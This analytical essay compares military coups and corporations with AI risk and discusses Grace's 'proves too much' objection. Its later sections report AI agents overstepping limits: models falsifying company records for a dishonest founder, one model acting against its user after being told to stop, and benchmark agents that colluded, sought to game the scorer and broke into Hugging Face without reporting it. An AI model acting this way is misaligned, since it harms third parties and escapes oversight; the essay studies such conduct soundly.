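A rival count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, the success rate is 54 per cent, close to Powell and Thyne's. Including them lowers it to 41 per cent, and many other conspiracies must have gone undiscovered.

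Although about half of coup attempts succeed, any given army would not necessarily have an even chance of taking power. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. A government that became harder to overthrow would face fewer attempts, but those that still took place might succeed as often as before.

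### An officer decides whether to join

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). They backed whichever side they expected to win, because they cared about their own interests and the safety of their men. Singh also studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and his book *Seizing Power* (2014) rejects the views that coups are like small battles, which the better armed side should win, or like violent elections, which the more popular side should win.

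Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of such a game as one in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing".

Imagine a colonel who commands a battalion near the capital. If he joins a coup and it wins, he gains 1, perhaps a promotion. If he joins and it fails, he loses 5, because he may go to prison or face a firing squad. Staying out pays 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth

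p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. This is the condition under which the manager emptied the company's accounts, with a prize of 1, a penalty of 5 and no rent to give up.

A colonel's chance of success, unlike a manager's, depends mostly on what other officers do. Suppose ten colonels each command a battalion near the capital, and a coup wins if six of them join. If every colonel expects the others to join, each is certain of success and all ten join. If every colonel expects the others to stay in barracks, nobody joins. Their weapons and their opinion of the president could be the same in both cases.

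Fear of the winners can lower the threshold. Suppose a victorious junta would dismiss anyone who had stayed out, a loss of 4 for the colonel. Staying out is now worth −4p, so he joins if 6p − 5 is greater than −4p, which means p is above one half. Plotters therefore benefit from threatening officers who try to stay neutral. A government that punishes neutrality raises the threshold again.

Ringleaders stand to gain more. A general who expects to become president might value success at 5, and with the same penalty he needs only slightly better than even odds. This may partly explain why about half of all attempts fail, although an ordinary officer should demand a 5 in 6 chance of success before joining. Plotters also deceive the officers they need. Australian Outlook, the blog of the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how they bluff officers into believing that most of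 the army has already changed sides, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact".

### Broadcasts and bluffs

The bluff works best if every officer hears it at once. Suppose our colonel puts the chance of success at 50 per cent, which makes joining worth −2 to him. Then a general announces on national television that the army has taken power. If this raises the colonel's estimate to 90 per cent, joining is worth 0.4. A private telephone call with the same news would raise his estimate much less. He might believe the caller, but he wouldn't know whether the other colonels had got the call too, and the coup's success depends on whether they join. Singh told On the Media that Twitter likewise spreads news quickly but privately, so people don't know what everybody else has seen.

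This is why plotters hurry to the television station. On Singh's account, they should show their faces and use their airtime to claim that they have already won, rather than to criticise the government. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. A general who gives his name has staked his life on the outcome, and other officers can see that. King Juan Carlos of Spain used the same method against a coup in 1981, when he put on his uniform and condemned it on television. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

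Singh's theory also helps explain why senior officers succeed more often than junior ones. A general has connections throughout the army, and other officers expect him to have support, whereas a captain has to start shooting to be taken seriously. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) presents a new dataset in which soldiers lead most coups and high-ranking officers are the largest group of leaders.

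Many coup plots collapse long before the coup begins. Plotters have to recruit people without knowing how they will respond, and anyone they approach could report them. If each officer they approach has a 5 per cent chance of informing the government, the plot has about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret after ten approaches and a 36 per cent chance after twenty. But plotters who recruit hardly anyone must rely on strangers to join on the day, when it is least clear who is winning.

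A coup attempt can collapse just as quickly once it is under way. In Moscow in August 1991, the hardline Soviet leaders who tried to take power had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin persuaded the public and the army that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters. By the time the plotters were due to attack the parliament building, they doubted that their troops would obey. They called off the attack, and the coup failed soon afterwards.

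Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer hope to control all the news, and that street protests matter more than Singh's theory allows. The Turkish plotters captured television stations and still lost, because President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Benin in December 2025, about a dozen plotters broadcast from the national television station and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and a West African regional force joined in. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, this convinced any officers who were still undecided that the government would win. That supports the idea that officers follow the likely winner, but the broadcast wasn't enough to convince them that the plotters would win.

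Singh's dismissal of beliefs and loyalty looks weaker. Orbach notes that seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely were in Ghana, and offers two cases from outside the period Singh covers. In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the plotters could no longer credibly claim the army's support once people learned he had survived. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals sympathised. Their support disappeared after the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress them. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz adds an example from Singh's own research. Plotters in Ghana in 1967 created plenty of confusion and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but loyal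 middle-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

Singh could reply that shared beliefs matter because officers use them to predict what other officers will do. A German colonel who detested Hitler still had to consider how soldiers who admired Hitler would act. But if loyalty to a ruler can make a coup look hopeless before it starts, governments still have good reason to cultivate it.

### Egypt, Manchuria and Rostov

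A coup usually replaces one government with another for a few years. Three cases show how much the results of losing control over soldiers can vary.

The sultans of Egypt bought boys from abroad, most of them Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. These slave soldiers, the Mamluks, had no relatives in Egypt to favour, and Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on them heavily. He died in 1249, while Louis IX of France was invading the country. The Mamluks helped defeat the French and capture Louis in the spring of 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah had begun giving important posts to his own followers, and within weeks of the victory the Mamluks killed him. Their commanders took the throne, and Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's warning about armies that have just removed the threat that kept them loyal.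 The Mamluks also seem to have been loyal to al-Salih personally, as the man who had bought and trained them, and this loyalty did not extend to his son.

The Kwantung Army was a Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. On 18 September 1931 some of its officers blew up a short stretch of the line and blamed Chinese soldiers, as a pretext to attack. The cabinet in Tokyo decided to keep the conflict small, but the army kept advancing, and the Japanese commander in Korea sent it reinforcements without the emperor's permission. The cabinet then agreed to pay for the reinforcements. Within about five months the army had overrun most of Manchuria. The public cheered, and the officers who had planned the attack went on to higher posts. They never tried to remove the prime minister, so this was not a coup on Powell and Thyne's definition. But the government had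 lost control of its army, and the officers had set Japan on a path to full-scale war with China in 1937.

The Russian state paid for Wagner, a private military company, to fight in Ukraine. In June 2023 the defence ministry told Wagner's men to sign contracts with it, which would have ended the independence of their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. He rebelled, saying he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not the president. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. Few regular soldiers tried to stop it on the ground, but hardly any joined it. President Putin denounced the rebellion on television as treason. That evening Prigozhin turned the column round in return for a promise that he would not be prosecuted. Two months later he died in a plane crash. His men had been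 able to drive hundreds of kilometres because most officers were waiting to see who would win, but he couldn't take Moscow unless officers joined him.

### What limited the losses, and where the limits failed

In most of these cases, the need for human soldiers limited the losses. A general needs hundreds or thousands of people to occupy a capital, and any of them might refuse, delay or inform on him. This protection would weaken if AI could replace them. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had tanks, but they gave up when they began to doubt that their orders would be obeyed.

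Soldiers also expect to go on living in the country they fight over. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men for a lost cause or have them fire on fellow soldiers if they could avoid it. Both sides in a coup usually want to govern the country and not ruin it, so the weaker side tends to surrender or flee. Some plotters arrange to leave office. After a 2005 coup in Mauritania, the new leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running.

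Military rulers also have trouble staying in power, and those who are never overthrown eventually die. In *Appendix C* McMahon and Slantchev explain that a junta faces the guardianship dilemma in a worse form, because other officers may want to replace it and it can hardly underfund its own army. It can dismiss capable officers who seem disloyal, but that weakens the army. In Niger, Tchiani justified his coup by citing the elected government's failure against jihadist rebels, but the war then got worse. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes soldiers at one garrison who mutinied in 2025 over poor living conditions and supply shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The men who rebelled in August 2026 included frontline soldiers from the region where the army had suffered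 some of its heaviest losses.

These limits protected some people much better than others. Soldiers who hesitate to shoot each other have often been willing to shoot civilians or foreigners. The Kwantung Army's officers didn't have to persuade their men to attack fellow Japanese, and the officers never received the punishment that should have deterred them. The war that began in 1937 killed more than ten million people, most of them Chinese.

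A regime can survive its ruler's death. Mamluk sultans reigned for five or six years on average, and many lost the throne to other Mamluks, but the regime lasted 267 years because it kept buying and training new boys. A short-lived government can also do lasting damage. Powell and Thyne trace 25 years of violence in Bangladesh to a coup in 1975.

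## Does the case for AI risk prove too much about corporations?

Companies and armies have escaped control many times, and humanity has survived every case. That history can count against the case for AI risk. If the usual reasons for fearing powerful AI apply equally well to corporations, which have not ended the world, those reasons may be flawed. Philosophers would say that the case for AI risk then "proves too much", because the same reasoning would also establish something false. Grace (2022) works through this objection step by step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

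### Putting "corporation" in place of "AI"

Grace reconstructs the standard case for AI risk from her many conversations with people who worry about AI. The case is that "superhuman" systems, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person, will probably pursue goals. The outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and if most of the systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future. Grace then rewrites the case with "corporation" in place of "AI".

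The claim about pursuing goals applies fairly easily to corporations. People want AI systems that pursue goals because the owner can name an objective and leave the system to work out how to reach it. Shareholders set up a shipping company for much the same reason. Grace gives two further reasons to expect goal-directed AI. The first is that training may produce it even when the developers didn't intend it. This has no obvious equivalent for a company, but she doesn't think the argument depends on it. The second is that an agent whose preferences conflict is under some pressure to make them consistent. Companies face this pressure too. If one division of the shipping company kept selling ships that another division bought back at a higher price, somebody would eventually stop it.

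The claim about bad goals rests on three reasons. First, it is hard to find useful goals that would be safe for a powerful agent to pursue, because most goals give the agent a reason to seek more control, and it may sacrifice things people value that its goal leaves out. Second, it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous later. Third, even if people agreed on a good goal, they would not know how to give it reliably to an AI system. The second reason applies to companies almost unchanged, since Grace's example for AI is already a system whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. Giving a company a specific goal is also hard. In version (d) of the shipping story, the board could not get its own ships out of a dangerous strait, although everyone involved wanted to leave.

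In the standard case for AI risk, AI systems could take control quickly, through new weapons or clever schemes, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence until people have little left. Corporations also accumulate money and influence, and they can do things no individual could. For example, SpaceX can design a better rocket than any engineer working alone.

If the rewritten argument is right, corporations will probably make the future about as bad as an empty universe. Grace accepts that it points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally see those problems as a threat to human survival.

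### What the objection establishes

Most of the reasons for expecting AI to destroy humanity seem to apply to corporations too, yet corporations have not destroyed it. Those reasons are therefore not enough, and anyone who wants to keep the conclusion about AI has to add a premise that is true of AI and false of corporations. Grace suggests some candidates. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She doesn't reject these explanations, but points out that they are missing from the original argument, so nobody who relies on it has had to show that AI will be different in those respects.

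This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that AI is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone believed any highly capable agent with imperfect goals had an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The history of corporations is a good reason to drop that belief. They might instead think that the 80 per cent applies only to agents that meet some further condition, and that AI has an even chance of meeting it. If they see no danger otherwise, their estimate for AI falls to 40 per cent, which is still alarming. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could be confident that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

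The missing premise may also be a matter of degree. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a wiki page, says the argument's success depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from ours, how much smarter it is than everyone else, how easily it could cause destruction, and how strongly it pursues its goals. Corporations might resemble dangerous AI in all these respects, but not to the degree the argument requires. A related page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, calls the standard case "suggestive but not watertight".

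AI Impacts' 2024 list of ten arguments repeats Grace's objection. It also uses companies to answer a different argument, that people will lose control by leaving most decisions to AI systems that make better decisions than they do. Companies already outperform individuals at many things, and individuals protect themselves by learning which companies to trust and by switching to other companies. They might do the same with AI systems. This would work only as long as people could tell which systems were trustworthy and had a real choice between them.

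### Are corporations just too weak?

One reply to Grace is that no corporation has a clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one person in every 4,000. These workers share only some of its aims, and keeping them informed and working together takes great effort. AI developers, however, keep building more capable systems. On this view, they will eventually build systems that humanity could not overpower, whatever happens when AI first becomes more capable than one person.

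That improves on the version of the case that Grace attacks. She argues that being somewhat cleverer than one person adds little power, because human power comes mainly from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, and it still took years after the mathematician John von Neumann joined. An AI system would need to match a large society, or win the help of one, before it could overpower everyone else.

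The point about the number of employees is the weaker part of the reply, because a small organisation can hire the strength it lacks, as the East India Company did. But it then depends on the people it hires, and their divided loyalties can limit it more than its size does.

Adding people also makes an organisation cleverer more slowly than one might expect. A shipping company can employ a naval architect, a maritime lawyer and a fuel trader, who together know more than any one person could. But its legal advice is only about as good as its best lawyer can give. It can ask many people for ideas and choose the best, though the benefit of each extra person soon shrinks. Suppose the quality of one manager's plan averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of plans fall between 90 and 110. If the company could always pick the best of several independent plans, its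 choice would average about 115 with ten managers, 125 with a hundred and 132 with a thousand, so the last 900 managers would add only about seven points.

Real companies would probably do worse than that, because colleagues tend to think alike and someone has to recognise the best plan. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected that move.

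Organisations can do a lot of work at once but are slow to respond to anything new. A thousand clerks can check a thousand invoices in the time one clerk takes to check one, but a decision that needs approval from five managers in turn takes at least as long as the five approvals combined. This slowness gives governments, which are also slow, some chance of keeping up with companies.

These limits help explain why corporations are less dangerous than their size suggests. But they answer the objection about corporations only if AI systems don't have the same limits. The reply also assumes that AI systems will gain power faster than everyone else. A modern soldier is much more destructive than a soldier in 1500, but he can't conquer a country alone, because other people's weapons have improved too. If many AI systems watched each other, their growing abilities might largely cancel out, unless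 they worked together against people.

### Governments as a closer comparison

Corporations may be the wrong human groups to compare with AI. People who worry about AI worry mostly about the most powerful systems, and the most powerful human organisations are governments. By the mid-1980s governments had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and they came close to using them several times. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

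Governments have also caused mass deaths in peacetime. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials exaggerated their harvests to meet Mao Zedong's targets, and the state took grain based on these false figures. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. A powerful organisation had pursued a measurable target at the expense of the people it was supposed to serve, which is close to how AI would behave under the standard case for AI risk.

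Corporations have a good record partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, and a company that began to rival the state would risk losing its powers, as the East India Company eventually did. If corporations had been the strongest organisations on Earth, some might have behaved as badly as governments have. If people who had never formed a group larger than a family asked us whether bigger organisations would be dangerous, we would mislead them by describing companies and leaving out states.

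The comparison with governments makes Grace's example less comforting, but it doesn't repair the original argument. No government has ruled the whole world, and none has lasted for ever. China's leaders abandoned the worst policies of the Great Leap Forward once they could no longer ignore the famine. A nuclear war would probably result from rivalry between governments that would all prefer to avoid it, whereas the standard case for AI risk is about agents that get what they want. Governments' record is a reason to fear powerful organisations in general, but it doesn't show whether AI systems would be worse.

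### Corporations as the real danger

People who liken corporations to misaligned AI draw very different conclusions. Some say that corporations threaten human values and that governments should control them much more tightly, or even abolish them. Others point out that corporations have helped to make people far richer over the past two centuries, and conclude that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, can't be so bad. A third group hopes that whatever keeps corporations under control will also work on AI. These people already disagree about corporations, so the likeness alone cannot show which of them is right about AI.

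The science fiction writer Ted Chiang takes the critical view of corporations. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang compares this system to a technology start-up, which tries to grow as fast as it can and destroy its competitors. He says the strawberry picker lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run corporations have this ability, he says, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang was far more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligent AI.

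Chiang doesn't accept that the two dangers are equal, however, because he doubts that the danger from superintelligent AI exists. He considers superintelligence so poorly defined that it could take almost any form, including a mathematician that only proves theorems. Perrigo's *Time* profile, *Ted Chiang*, quotes him as finding it "jarring" when people discuss computers making themselves superintelligent as if this were really going to happen.

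Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, accepts that corporations and superintelligent machines would both pursue a goal relentlessly, with little incentive to respect other human values. But Alexander denies that this likeness is evidence against AI risk. Stars resemble fusion power plants, and nobody concludes from this that we will never build them. He also rejects Chiang's suggestion that technology billionaires imagined dangerous AI in their own image, since philosophers and scientists had described the danger before the billionaires took it up.

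Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used AI to illustrate it. They have a point, but Chiang does say that the billionaires' fears, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat. His main reason for doubting the threat is that superintelligence could take any form. This gives his doubt little support because, as one reader noted, if superintelligence could take a billion forms, there is little reason to assume that most would be safe.

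Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made the same comparison in a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig that month, calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs" (Stross 2017). A company has to bring in money or go under, whatever it makes, so nearly all companies end up pursuing revenue. Stross gives the example of the car industry, which, together with the oil companies, road builders and insurers around it, sells cars even though accidents kill about 1.25 million people every year. Regulation has made cars much safer, but regulators often come from the industries they regulate, and laws often arrive late. By the time European rules on website cookies took effect in 2011, for example, companies had other ways of tracking people.

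Stross saw little sign in 2017 that self-directed AI was coming, but his argument is less reassuring about AI than Chiang's. He thinks the law would cope even worse with "true AIs", which could change too fast for it. He also describes corporations as less single-minded than the AI of the thought experiments, because they have several aims at once and partly serve whoever runs them. Nor do they last long. He puts the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms at 60 years in the 1950s and under 20 by 2017. The comparison between corporations and AI remains popular, and Mishra (2025), in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, credits Stross with changing how he thinks about AI.

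A reader of AI Impacts' list went further than either writer and thought it fairly obvious that some corporations could pose an existential risk "if left unchecked". The reader declined to give a number when asked how likely this was. Governments have checked corporations, though imperfectly, so we can learn little from corporations' record about what they would do unchecked. People also don't have to choose between worrying about corporations and worrying about AI, since corporations are building the most powerful AI systems.

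### What survival so far can show

Grace also finds it unlikely, at first sight, that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, because "no other entity has ever done that". This kind of evidence is stronger when the record is longer and when the new danger more closely resembles past ones.

Suppose that large corporations have existed for 400 years and have had the same chance of destroying humanity each year. If that chance were 1 per cent, the probability of surviving this long would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so we can be fairly confident that it was lower. If it were 0.1 per cent, the probability would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. Our survival is therefore compatible with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which adds up to nearly 10 per cent a century. Corporations are also more powerful now than in 1626, so surviving the early years is weaker evidence about today's risk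 than this calculation assumes.

The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Even if the risk of a catastrophic nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since then, the world would have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one so far.

Humanity's survival is also limited as evidence that corporations are safe, because anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived, however dangerous corporations had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The record of smaller disasters is less biased because people live to count them. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, and no corporate accident has come anywhere near killing everyone. That is somewhat reassuring, although the worst disaster so far may be a poor guide to the worst one possible.

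It is less clear how much reassurance carries over to AI. People had used explosives in war for centuries before a single bomb first destroyed a city, in August 1945. But many warnings of unprecedented disaster have turned out to be wrong. Grace mentions the "population bomb", the fear that a growing population would outrun its resources. The abstract argument was compelling, but it didn't happen. A lack of precedent justifies some doubt about AI catastrophe, but not ignoring an argument that this case is different.

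The record of corporations would be more relevant to AI if we knew that the same things would restrain both. A company's employees can refuse orders, its rivals can take its customers, and governments can close it down. If none of these restraints worked on AI, a long history of tolerable corporations would be little evidence that AI would be tolerable too.

The record of corporations is strong evidence against the claim that any agent with imperfect goals will destroy us once it is more capable than a person. It cannot rule out narrower claims about agents with some feature that corporations lack.

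### Candidates for the missing premise

The standard case would withstand Grace's objection if at least one of the following were true of AI but not of corporations, and the difference were large enough to matter.

- **Power:** AI systems could become more capable than the rest of humanity together, even when people have the best available tools.
- **Independence from staff:** An AI system could act without employees or soldiers who might refuse, resign or inform on it.
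- **Unity:** The parts or copies of an AI system would share its aims closely enough to avoid the quarrels and coordination costs of human groups.
- **Consistency:** An AI system would pursue its goals more single-mindedly than a corporation, including in situations its designers did not foresee.
- **Alien goals:** An AI system's goals would overlap less with human welfare than those of an organisation run by people.
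- **Long horizons:** An AI system would care enough about the distant future to make seizing control worthwhile.
- **Speed:** AI systems would act too quickly for courts, regulators and voters to respond.
- **Self-improvement:** AI systems could increase their own abilities much faster than a corporation can by hiring people or buying equipment.
- **Weak outside checks:** No government, competitor or other AI system would be able and willing to stop a dangerous AI system.
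- **Survival without people:** An AI system could keep going after human society had collapsed, whereas a corporation would lose its workers and customers.

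## How AI agents differ from human groups

Most of these candidate differences also appear in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. He accepts that corporations can plan, understand the wider world and deceive people, because the humans in them can. But he adds another difference, that an AI system could grow as a single mind instead of hiring more people. Yudkowsky concludes that it is a fallacy to call corporations superintelligences and reason from there about how dangerous AI is. His conclusion is fair if the differences are real, but he mostly asserts them.

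He has in mind a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence that would turn everything within reach into paperclips. Today's AI agents are far weaker, and their owners have some advantages that no employer has over his staff. An owner can record what an agent does, test it thousands of times, retrain it and switch it off, and the law doesn't let the agent own anything.

### Speed and size

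An AI system could think much faster than a person, whereas hiring more people doesn't make a company decide any faster. If the shipping company's AI system thinks 50 times as fast as a manager, it can do almost a year's worth of thinking between weekly board meetings. Yudkowsky adds that speed could magnify a small lead. If one AI project's system reaches this speed two months before its nearest rival's, it can do about eight years' worth of thinking in that time.

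Fast thinking helps an AI agent less when the work involves waiting. A ship takes weeks to cross the Pacific, however fast its owner thinks. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to get around many material obstacles, for example by designing its own organisms, but that would require much more than speed. Work on a computer network involves little waiting, so fast agents seem likely to cause trouble there first.

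A large mind might also have better ideas than many small ones. AISafety.info, an introductory website, suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. People share ideas slowly, in speech and writing, while the parts of one large AI system could exchange information much faster. Nobody knows how large this advantage would be. The AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 worked more like a human group than like one large mind. They wrote each other messages, duplicated each other's work and sometimes got in each other's way.

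### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky thinks corporations hardly try to improve how they reason. Few have set up internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and its attempts to make better decisions often just add bureaucracy. An AI system might be able to rewrite its own program, and each improvement might make it better at finding the next.

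How far this process goes depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a system starts at 100 on some scale of ability and its first round of improvement adds 10 points. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the system will never pass 120. If each round adds 20 per cent more than the one before, it will reach about 360 after ten rounds and keep accelerating. We can't use the history of corporations to predict which pattern AI would follow, because no corporation has been able to attempt this process.

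### Staff who might refuse

Yudkowsky says that even tobacco companies are made up of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors manoeuvring itself into destroying everyone, including its own members, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once. The law can also punish these people individually. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get much of the benefit, but whoever arranged the murder could go to prison.

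An AI system has no staff who can be frightened, but it may still refuse harmful requests because developers train it to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 13 AI models do so. Each model acted as assistant to a fictional founder who was closing down his start-up and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered or created company records to hide evidence against him every time. GPT-5.4 did so 17 times, Claude Opus 4.8 once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. These figures are not a fair ranking, because the experimenters were looking for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenario mainly using two particular models. But they do suggest that a dishonest employer could try several AI bookkeepers until he found one that seldom refused.

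The founder could also ask a reluctant model again in a new conversation, where, unlike a human bookkeeper, it would not remember the first request. If a model helps in one run out of 20, and each new conversation is independent, he has a 64 per cent chance of getting help at least once in 20 tries. But AI staff can also inform on their employer. In one run, GPT-5.5 passed the evidence to a lawyer, and later used the founder's laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop.

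### Twenty insiders

Suppose a plot to take over the shipping company needs 20 insiders, each with a 5 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all 20 join is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, if they decide independently, but 5 per cent if they are copies of one AI system and always decide alike.

Copies of an AI would also keep a plot secret more easily. If each insider has a 10 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of 20 independent people does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. For 20 perfect copies, which would all make the same choice, it is 10 per cent.

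The copies are no more disloyal than the people on average, since the expected number willing to rob the safe is one in both cases. People are the bigger risk when a single insider can do the harm, because the chance that at least one of the 20 people is willing is 64 per cent, against 5 per cent for the copies. But institutions protect what matters most by requiring several people to agree. A large payment needs two signatures, and a general needs his battalions to obey. This protection depends on those people not all failing at the same time. Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for many agents failing in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause, such as being copies of one model.

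Real plotters' decisions depend on one another. Plotters recruit each other, and the officers Singh studied joined coups when they expected other officers to join. Suppose the first insider has a 5 per cent chance of joining, and each of the others has an 80 per cent chance once those before have joined. The chance that all 20 join is then 0.05 × 0.8¹⁹, or about 1 in 1,400. Plotters can also choose whom to ask. If 5 per cent of a company's 1,000 employees would join, there are 50 possible recruits, and the difficulty is finding 20 of them without asking the wrong person.

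Copies don't always make the same decision. They may receive different instructions and read different documents, and even identical copies with identical instructions can act differently, because these systems usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the copies are inclined to join a plot 5 per cent of the time, but each then still has a 10 per cent chance of staying out. The chance that all 20 join falls to 0.6 per cent. But if 15 are enough for the plot, the chance of getting at least that many is still almost 5 per cent. Refusals matter more if the copies that refuse also report the plot. If half of them did, the chance of getting at least 15 copies without a report would fall below 2 per cent.

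### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. OpenAI described the incident in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, also investigated it at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

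Many of the test's tasks could not be solved in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and one of them found a place where it could leave messages for the rest. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it, so they looked for a way to fool the program. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. The attack was pointless even as a way to get a passing score, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answer.

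About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, far more than the organisers of a coup could normally hope for. But only about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined, much as officers join a coup once it seems to be winning.

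The agents also recruited and pressured each other. Some looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and urged them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent gave in.

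The agents did not always cooperate. They interfered with each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and at least one accidentally posted under another's name. The copies also behaved differently in different circumstances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

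Some agents refused to take part in the attack, including one that called it malicious, and OpenAI found others that considered it unethical. When an agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. But doubts usually made little difference. One agent wrote that the attack went beyond what it had been asked to do, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking.

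No agent told a human, and when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered it. Some didn't think it was their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. In the example of the 20 insiders, refusals did little to stop the plot unless the copies that refused also reported it. Refusals without reports did little here too. Developers could presumably give agents a way to report problems and train them to use it.

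OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which agents work together on shared tasks. If so, the behaviour was at least partly learned in OpenAI's training, and different training might weaken it. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model can act together on a large scale without anyone planning it, but weaker evidence that AI systems in general will cooperate against people.

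### Records that people can read

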